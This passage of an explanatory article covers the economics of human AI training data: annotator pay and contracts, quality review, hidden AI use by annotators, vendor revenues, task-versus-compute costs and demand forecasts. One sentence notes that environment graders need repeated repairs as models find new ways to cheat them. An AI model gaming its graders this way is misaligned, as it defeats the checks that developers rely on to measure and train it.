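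Generalists can also lose a project and then be offered the same work at lower pay. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, saying that the project's scope had changed. The workers soon received invitations to a new project that paid $16 an hour for what Dzieza reports was exactly the same work.

Expert annotators may not be needed for long if the model learns quickly. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models in Portuguese and creative writing, found that her corrections became unnecessary within about a week.

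### Checking work that only one person has done

When labels are cheap, a vendor can show each item to five people and use the most common answer. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. The four extra opinions cost 20 cents at five cents a label, but at Mercor's average rate they would cost $1,470 for a task that takes three and a half hours.

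Voting wouldn't work for most of these tasks because five lawyers would write five different rubrics, and there might be no majority. Vendors therefore have a second person review the finished work, so the result depends heavily on that reviewer.

Fowler saw how this can go wrong on a video captioning project. Reviewers scored each annotator's work from 1 to 5, and most annotators got about 2. The feedback included orders to replace "red" with "maroon" and "t-shirt" with "a t-shirt". Managers recruited new reviewers from the highest-scoring annotators. If the scores partly reflect the reviewers' taste in wording, this selects new reviewers with the same taste, and reviewers and annotators agree more often without the captions becoming more accurate.

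Another option is to have a second expert redo a random sample of each person's tasks. If an annotator gets one task in five wrong, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one mistake. But if the project ends after three tasks, checking all of them has only a 49% chance of finding a mistake. Short projects make it hard to learn whose work to trust, and when people leave, their experience is lost. A vendor can also plant known errors in finished tasks to test its reviewers, as OpenAI did with bugs for CriticGPT, but an expert has to write convincing ones.

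The instructions can also keep the customer from getting the judgment they are paying for. On Fowler's first project, annotators had to justify their scores, and managers told them to copy phrases word for word from the guidelines. Copying makes the justifications easy to compare, but it omits any reason not in the guidelines.

### Annotators who secretly use AI

Vendors sell human expertise, and most forbid annotators to use AI to produce it, but the ban is hard to enforce. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had workers on Mechanical Turk summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a program that detects synthetic text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study, the estimate was about 30%, and it fell by roughly half when the researchers asked people not to use AI and made it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste.

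These were crowd workers doing a short task that ChatGPT could already do well, so the percentages may not apply to experts. The evidence about experts is more anecdotal. Employees of data vendors told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to screen out AI-written work. A retail specialist had eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her question too hard for a model, and then had another chatbot make it sound less like AI. Her case suggests that tighter deadlines can cause the cheating that monitoring is meant to prevent.

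The harm this does depends on the task. A model-written question can still be useful if it is realistic, the model fails it and a person supplies a correct answer. A model-written rubric does more harm, because models tend to leave out the criteria that experts consider most important.

Secret AI use is especially harmful to gold labels. Suppose a judge model overstates a chatbot's error rate by two percentage points, and a developer buys human labels to correct it. If annotators copied 30% of those labels from the same judge, the human labels will differ from the judge's by only 1.4 points on average. The corrected error rate will still be 0.6 points too high, and buying more such labels won't help. Copying also makes the judge look more reliable than it is. If honest annotators agree with it 80% of the time, the measured agreement will be 86% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 100%).

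The article *Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?* contrasts Prolific's ban with the acceptance of AI tools elsewhere, and argues that bans are probably futile because detection is an arms race. It recommends that platforms let people use AI openly, train them to do it well and give them more responsibility for checking its output. Handshake AI suggests that experts can improve rubrics drafted by a model, so open use would suit that work. It wouldn't suit gold labels for testing a model, which must be independent of the model. For those labels, paying annotators for enough time may work better than monitoring their screens more closely.

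### Occasional contractors or full-time specialists

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments. In *Sweatshop data is over* (2025), they argue that short-term contractors can't teach models the harder parts of a job. An infrastructure engineer, for example, has to keep a system running when parts of it fail, protect it from attack and anticipate bottlenecks. Building an environment that tests all this takes several months of careful attention, so they want full-time specialists to do it, including some who know things about the job that nobody has written down.

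The argument favours the company's business, and the essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. The essay also does not compare data from contractors with data from full-time staff. But the argument fits what is known about environments. Graders need repeated repairs as models find new ways to cheat, and someone who has worked on a grader for months will understand its faults better than a newcomer.

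Hiring full-time staff makes less sense when a customer needs a little knowledge from each of many fields. In November 2025 Mercor advertised full-time positions at up to $200,000 a year. At the $170 an hour advertised for condensed matter physicists, $200,000 buys about 1,180 hours, or 29 weeks of full-time work. A company that needs a physicist for less time than that would save money with a contractor, even before counting benefits. Some experts are also useful because they still work in their field. The physicists who wrote the CritPt questions drew on their current research, and they would have less time for that research if they built environments all year.

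A company can combine the two by having permanent engineers maintain the environment and practising experts supply and check the tasks. Mercor, which built its business on contractors, has bought Deeptune, a start-up that makes simulated versions of workplace software such as Slack. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive discusses a coming shift among knowledge workers from repetitive analysis to building environments.

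### Why people accept the work, and why they object

Most of the workers in these accounts needed the money. Hiring was weak, and many blamed AI for losing their previous work. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes others who took the work because they thought training AI might be the only way to stay relevant. Some also enjoyed the work, and Katya said her first project was like having a real job.

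The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* shows how much annotators' terms of employment matter. Of the four freelance journalists profiled, two took jobs at Meta and xAI and earned more than they had in journalism. The other two worked by the hour for a start-up and by the task for a data vendor, and said that journalism usually paid better. Jobs at AI companies could still be insecure. Khaleda Khan's contract at xAI ended after six months, and she returned to freelancing, where she competed with the kind of system she had helped to train.

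Many people object to helping automate their own profession. A documentary-maker told a colleague it felt like "being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave". Mimi, a screenwriter in Dzieza's feature, was more troubled by the surveillance and by having no guaranteed hours or breaks. Several experienced professionals complained about managers in their early twenties who gave contradictory instructions and threatened to remove anyone who worked too slowly. Some annotators also came across violent or sexual material without warning.

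The economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that if AI companies can play workers off against each other, each worker will sell their knowledge before someone else undercuts them, and prices will fall for the whole profession. He suggests organisations like unions that would own and sell the data collectively. These organisations would be hard to set up while contractors can't tell one another what they work on, and a vendor could respond by recruiting in another country.

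### Employees or contractors?

Vendors treat annotators as independent contractors, so they don't have to give them the minimum wage, overtime pay, paid leave or unemployment benefits. Mercor paid $16 an hour on the Meta project, which was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. Annotators have sued several vendors, arguing that they are employees. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports on one such case in California. By early 2026, annotators had filed three proposed or certified class actions against Mercor within six months, citing the company's "extraordinary control" over them.

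These disputes have so far led to more settlements and procedural arguments than answers about annotators' employment status. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle a class action, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, but a settlement doesn't decide whether the workers were employees. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale in May 2025, Gazetteer SF reported. In June 2026 Mercor asked a federal judge in Texas to send another proposed class action to arbitration, according to Morse's *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (2026). Arbitration would take the dispute out of open court and make a public ruling on annotators' status less likely.

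The federal test for whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor has just changed. Under the Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), a final rule announced on November 19, workers are contractors if they are in business for themselves and employees if they depend economically on the company. Randall (2026), in *DOL finalizes independent contractor rule, easing advisor classification fears*, describes this as a two-factor test. The department says the rule closely resembles its 2021 rule, in which the two main factors were control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss.

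Annotators can decline tasks and work for several vendors, which suggests that they are contractors. But vendors set the pay, target times and method, and track the work by the second, which suggests that annotators are employees. Annotators paid by the hour also have little chance to increase their profit through investment or good management, as a business owner could.

The rule leaves state law in place, and California's is stricter. A company there generally has to show, among other things, that a contractor's work is outside the company's usual business. That would be difficult for a company that sells annotation, though a vendor might argue that it only connects experts with customers.

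## What human training data costs and how automation changes demand

Models now write most training examples, compare many of the answers and usually apply the rubrics, yet AI companies are paying people more for training data than ever. Spending can rise as models take over work because it depends on the price of the remaining human work as well as the amount. At the 2023 price of 67 cents each, 100,000 human comparisons cost $67,000. If a model takes over those comparisons and the developer instead buys 2,000 tasks that each take an expert eight hours at $105 an hour, the experts' pay alone comes to about $1.7 million.

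### What vendors earn and AI companies spend

Mercor's finances are unusually well documented because reporters obtained papers it had prepared for investors. According to The Information, a technology news site, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary, calls the 70% year-on-year growth, which greatly understates how fast revenue grew. Revenue for all of 2025 must have been about $360 million, so Mercor was earning about 3.4 times as fast in the first half of 2026 as in 2025.

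Mercor's gross revenue includes what it pays annotators. 茄子 reports that about two thirds goes to contractors, which would be roughly $410 million for the half-year. The split has changed little since Mercor was a recruitment business. Its first customer paid $500 a week for an engineer, who received about 70% of it (周, 2026, *揭秘Mercor*). In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

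Other vendors have grown quickly too. Most of the figures below are estimates from *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Handshake's figure comes from The Information, and Surge's comes from a Forbes interview quoted in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese investigation of the industry by 硅星人. An annualised figure is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

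| Vendor | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion | Annualised, October 2026 |
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion | Annualised, around Meta's investment |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 |
| Handshake (AI training only) | Nearly $1 billion | Annualised, 2026 |
| micro1 | $300 million | Annualised, April 2026 |
| Turing | $300 million | 2024 |
| Invisible | $134 million | 2024 |

These add up to about $7.4 billion. The total is very rough, because the dates differ and vendors sometimes supply one another, so the same money can be counted twice. Mercor, for instance, once recruited more than a thousand engineers for AI companies through Scale. In *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, investors and insiders estimate that AI companies spend over $10 billion a year on data, which is in the same range as this total. The feature also warns that there are no good statistics.

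AI companies disclose little about their spending on training data, but Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments. Computing costs far more. OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

### Why an expensive task can be worth buying

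Most tasks for training environments cost $200 to $2,000, and a few complex programming tasks reach $20,000. A developer deciding whether to pay that much also has to consider the computing that each task will use. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated it like this:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts × 5 training runs = $2,400

The first number is the length of one attempt, including the model's reasoning. The $15 is the price of a million output tokens from xAI's Grok 4 in August 2025. Erdil and colleagues use the selling price because chips used for training can't serve paying customers at the same time. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per task when it trained R1, and developers usually reuse a task in several research and production runs.

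The figure of 500,000 tokens per attempt was a forecast. Erdil and colleagues said attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens at the time, which gives $480 per task, and they expected attempts to become five times longer within a year.

They argue that tasks and computing are complements: each is worth more when the developer has more of the other. Suppose a developer has $1 million to spend on both, and computing costs $2,400 per task. It can train on 400 tasks priced at $100 each, or 208 tasks priced at $2,400 each. The better tasks have 24 times the price, but the total cost per task, including computing, only about doubles, from $2,500 to $4,800. They are therefore worth buying if the model learns about twice as much from each one.

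The result changes if computing is cheap. At $80 of computing per task, the same budget would cover about 5,560 cheap tasks or 403 expensive ones, and the model would have to learn almost 14 times as much from each expensive task as from each cheap one.

A simple formula captures the trade-off. Let d be the price of a task and c the cost of computing for it, and suppose that what the model learns from a task is proportional to d^a, where a is between 0 and 1. The developer learns most per dollar when:

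d = c × a / (1 − a)

The best price for a task therefore rises in proportion to the cost of computing, as Erdil and colleagues claim. The proportion depends on a, which measures how much more a model learns from a task when the developer pays more for it. If quadrupling the price doubles what the model learns, a is 0.5 and the developer should spend as much on the task as on computing. If quadrupling the price adds only 13%, a is about 0.09 and the developer should spend a tenth as much on the task as on computing.

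The figure of $2,400 is probably too high for a typical task. The price customers pay for tokens includes a markup, and could easily be three times what the tokens cost to produce. Many tasks are also short, so an attempt costs between 10 cents and $1 rather than $7.50, and 320 attempts cost $32 to $320. A developer can order more chips much faster than it can find more people to write good tasks, so spending on tasks may stay around a tenth of spending on computing.

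Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. The prices in Barber and Denain's interviews are lower, but still about 300 to 3,000 times the price of a comparison. Barber and Denain also expect developers to keep spending far more on computing than on environments. Erdil and colleagues' company, Mechanize, would benefit if customers accepted their argument, but the link between computing and the value of a good task holds even if their dollar amounts are too high.

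### A simple model of annotation jobs

Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more work for annotators. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Automation reduces demand for labour by moving tasks to machines, while new tasks that people do better than machines increase it. Automation also makes the product cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, which creates more of the work that people still do.

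For annotation, the change in total hours is the hours of new expert work minus the hours of old work that machines take over. In this invented example, a developer starts with a million comparisons that take generalists three minutes each at $20 an hour, and 5,000 tasks that take experts four hours each at $100 an hour. A model then takes over 90% of the comparisons, while the expert tasks get harder and take five hours:

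| | Generalist hours | Expert hours | Total hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 50,000 | 20,000 | 70,000 | $3.0 million |
| Expert tasks double | 5,000 | 50,000 | 55,000 | $5.1 million |
| Expert tasks triple | 5,000 | 75,000 | 80,000 | $7.6 million |
| Expert tasks double, but models do most of the drafting | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | $1.6 million |

In the second row, pay rises by 70% while hours fall by 21%, so vendors' revenue is a poor measure of how many people have work. Total hours rise only if experts gain more than the 45,000 hours that generalists lose. In the last row, models draft the tasks and experts spend an hour and a half correcting each one. The developer would have to order more than four times as many of these tasks to bring total hours back to 70,000. It might, since each task would cost $150 in pay instead of $500.

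In every version, generalists lose nine tenths of their hours, and few of them can move into the expert jobs. David Autor and Neil Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), explain why automation can raise pay in one job and lower it in another. When machines take over the easy parts of a job, as computers did for accounting clerks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay tends to rise. When machines take over the hard parts, as computers did for inventory clerks, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall.

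Annotation as a whole has so far resembled accounting more closely, since models took over simple labels and left the specialised work to people. But critiques from models could have the opposite effect on a physicist's job if they let a graduate do most of the checking. The physicist would then check only the cases that the graduate can't follow, which may be too few to fill a working week.

### How much work is left to annotate

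New expert work has to come from skills that models don't yet have. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* tries to measure how many such skills there might be. It uses O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and the 18,797 tasks they involve. A language model matched the questions in 29 AI benchmarks to these tasks, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it.

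By this standard, the benchmarks covered 924 tasks, and only 208 occupations had even one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Coverage was best in computing and mathematics, with 29 of 36 occupations covered, and much lower among healthcare practitioners, with 12 of 89. The benchmarks covered many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, although AI could affect all three jobs.

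The gap in benchmark coverage is real but smaller than it looks. Mercor acknowledges that any incomplete list of benchmarks understates coverage. It also left out benchmarks that models had already mastered, so models may already do some of the "uncovered" tasks well. Many O*NET tasks involve physical work, which language models can't learn from documents. AI companies may also have private training data for tasks that have no public test. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing gaps because it sells tests and training data.

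Filling the gaps in testing would also be cheap. Five questions for each of the 17,873 uncovered tasks, at $1,000 a question, would cost about $89 million, which is less than Mercor's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026.

Training needs much more data. A Chinese model-training team told 硅星人 that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples were enough to train a model quite well in some specialised fields. At $1,000 an example, that would cost $10 million to $100 million per field. If each of 800 occupations needed its own set, the total would be $8 billion to $80 billion. At the industry's estimated rate of spending on data, the lower figure would take less than a year to spend and the higher one about eight years.

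How much data AI companies need depends on how far skills carry over from one job to another. A model that learns to reconcile accounts for a hospital may need very few examples to do it for a hotel. Mercor estimates, according to 硅星人, that leading AI companies have only 2% to 5% of the data they need, which would mean they need 20 to 50 times as much as they have. Data vendors such as Mercor have an incentive to assume that little carries over, while AI companies have reason to hope for the opposite.

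### Data that loses its value

Training data also becomes less useful as models improve, because a model learns little from a task it can already do. The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly this can happen. For this test, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's. When they introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

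Better models make it harder to write useful tasks. If a model succeeds on a share p of ordinary projects, and annotators can't predict which ones it will fail, the number of drafts they need to find 100 failures is:

100 / (1 − p)

If the model solves 2.5% of draft tasks, experts need to write about 103 to get 100 that it fails. They need 170 if it solves 41.3%, and 1,000 if it solves 90%. Experts can write fewer drafts by learning where the model is weak, but the linguist still found rubrics increasingly hard to write.

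A better model can therefore increase the work that goes into each useful task at first. Once a task costs more than the developer can gain from it, the developer stops buying in that field, so demand can rise for some time and then drop suddenly.

Vendors also have to keep finding new material. 硅星人 reports that they can rarely sell a customer the same data twice, and a buyer may turn 100,000 items into 300,000 by rewriting them automatically. A vendor that has covered one branch of law has to move on to another. This gives the industry steady work as long as there are branches left, but the experts in the first branch may not get any of it.

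The index also matters for annotators because their own work is remote and digital. A model that can complete a freelance project can probably also invent a realistic one, including its emails and spreadsheets. It would still need an independent way to check whether its answer was right.

### Records of real work

Developers can also buy records of work that people did for other reasons. One founder in China asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, and the friend instead suggested selling the data that the founder's app had collected on how people used it. According to 硅星人, a record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a workplace task with the whole process recorded for about 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500). These prices are similar to what developers pay for tasks that experts write from scratch.

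Some vendors buy the files of bankrupt companies. Humanlaya, a Chinese data company, wants firms that had about 100 employees at their peak, so that the emails, chats and business records show how a whole organisation worked. Engineers then rebuild the links between these records in a simulated office where a model can act. Using real records could replace some of the most expensive annotation, in which teams of professionals write the documents of an invented company. The bankrupt firm's employees may not be paid for the reuse of the documents they wrote.

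Records replace less of the grading. They can show that an employee offered a customer a discount, but often not why, or whether it was a good idea. A model trained to copy the records will also learn the firm's mistakes, which may have caused its bankruptcy. Experts still have to write the criteria for a good result, and 硅星人 reports that some tasks need 40 or 50 criteria, or more than a hundred. The simulated office also can't show what a real customer would have done if the employee had refused the discount.

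Records of real work also contain private information about people who never agreed to its use in training a model. Removing names is easy to automate, but the facts of a case in a lawyer's emails can be enough to identify the client. Written scenarios avoid this problem, which gives developers a reason to keep paying for them.

AI companies can get some training data without buying it. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from its users' data. When a paying customer rejects a suggestion and fixes the code by hand, they produce something very like a preference label and a demonstration.

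### A market with few buyers

About eight companies dominate spending on human data, according to Sacra, while *Feeding the machine* attributes the vast majority of it to about five. A vendor can therefore lose much of its business in a day. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a data breach in March 2026, and Dina (2026) writes in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the breach cost Mercor the customer. In *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, Hornstein identifies this reliance on a few customers as a risk for Mercor's investors.

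When a vendor loses a customer, the total amount of annotation doesn't necessarily fall. Handshake gained business when AI companies left Scale after Meta's investment, and again when Meta paused its contract with Mercor. Sacra estimates that Mercor also kept growing, from $2 billion a year in June to $3 billion in October. Annotators can follow the work to another vendor, though they may have to pass its tests and interviews first.

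Simultaneous spending cuts by several buyers would be much more serious. If five companies account for 90% of a $10 billion market and each spends a third less, demand falls by $3 billion. Some buyers are already more careful. 硅星人 reports that Chinese developers have started to calculate the return on each purchase. They train a model with and without a dataset to see whether it helped, and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be poor.

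AI companies are also doing more of the work themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". People familiar with DeepSeek told 硅星人 that nine tenths of its researchers work on data. At Chinese AI companies, teams may label data while they wait for computing time. In-house work reduces vendors' revenue without automating anything, so vendors' sales could fall even if demand for human work does not.

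Vendors are looking for more customers. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win business from Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Mercor also lists financial companies such as Citi and Ramp among its clients.

### Forecasts from buyers and sellers

In an internal forecast described in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, OpenAI put the cost of acquiring training data at $500 million for the year and expected it to decline. The forecast may predate much of the growth in expert annotation, and "training data" could include licensed text. OpenAI also benefits from telling investors that a cost will shrink, but it knows its own training plans better than any vendor does.

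The case for decline doesn't depend on that forecast. Models already write fine-tuning data, draft rubrics and check proofs, and they can learn from their own attempts in fields where the results can be checked independently. Each of these reduces the human hours needed for a given amount of training. Total hours will keep growing only if developers teach models new skills faster than automation reduces the work on old ones.

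Vendors and their investors expect that. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, from the research arm of a venture capital firm, says that human data work "has changed, but never disappeared" as training methods have moved on. That is true so far, but it covers only a few years in which models were worse than experts at most professional work, so it gives little guidance about what happens once models are better.

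Foody's stronger reason is that a model needs to know both how people do a job in general and how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. Company-specific knowledge is often private and differs between companies, so a model can't learn it once for all of them. It also changes whenever a company changes its rules. Even a model that knew accounting perfectly would need someone to tell it which expenses a certain firm allows.

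This argument is a reason to expect lasting demand for human knowledge, but not necessarily for hired annotators. A company's own employees know its rules. They could write the criteria themselves, or they could give the model the company's manuals and answer its questions about anything unclear. Mercor would then supply software and advice, and would need fewer experts per dollar of revenue.

Mercor told potential investors that its gross revenue would reach nearly $69 billion in 2030, according to 周, with 57% from about 2,000 of the largest companies and less than a third from makers of foundation models. Those large companies would pay Mercor an average of almost $20 million each that year. To reach its projection, Mercor would have to more than double its sales every year from their October level.

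In the same projections, Mercor's gross margin rises from 33% to 56%. Contractors and other direct costs would then take at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with about 67 cents now. On $69 billion of revenue, that could still be as much as $30 billion a year, many times what annotators earn from Mercor today. But if revenue stayed at its current annual rate of $3 billion, the higher margin would reduce those costs from about $2 billion to $1.3 billion.
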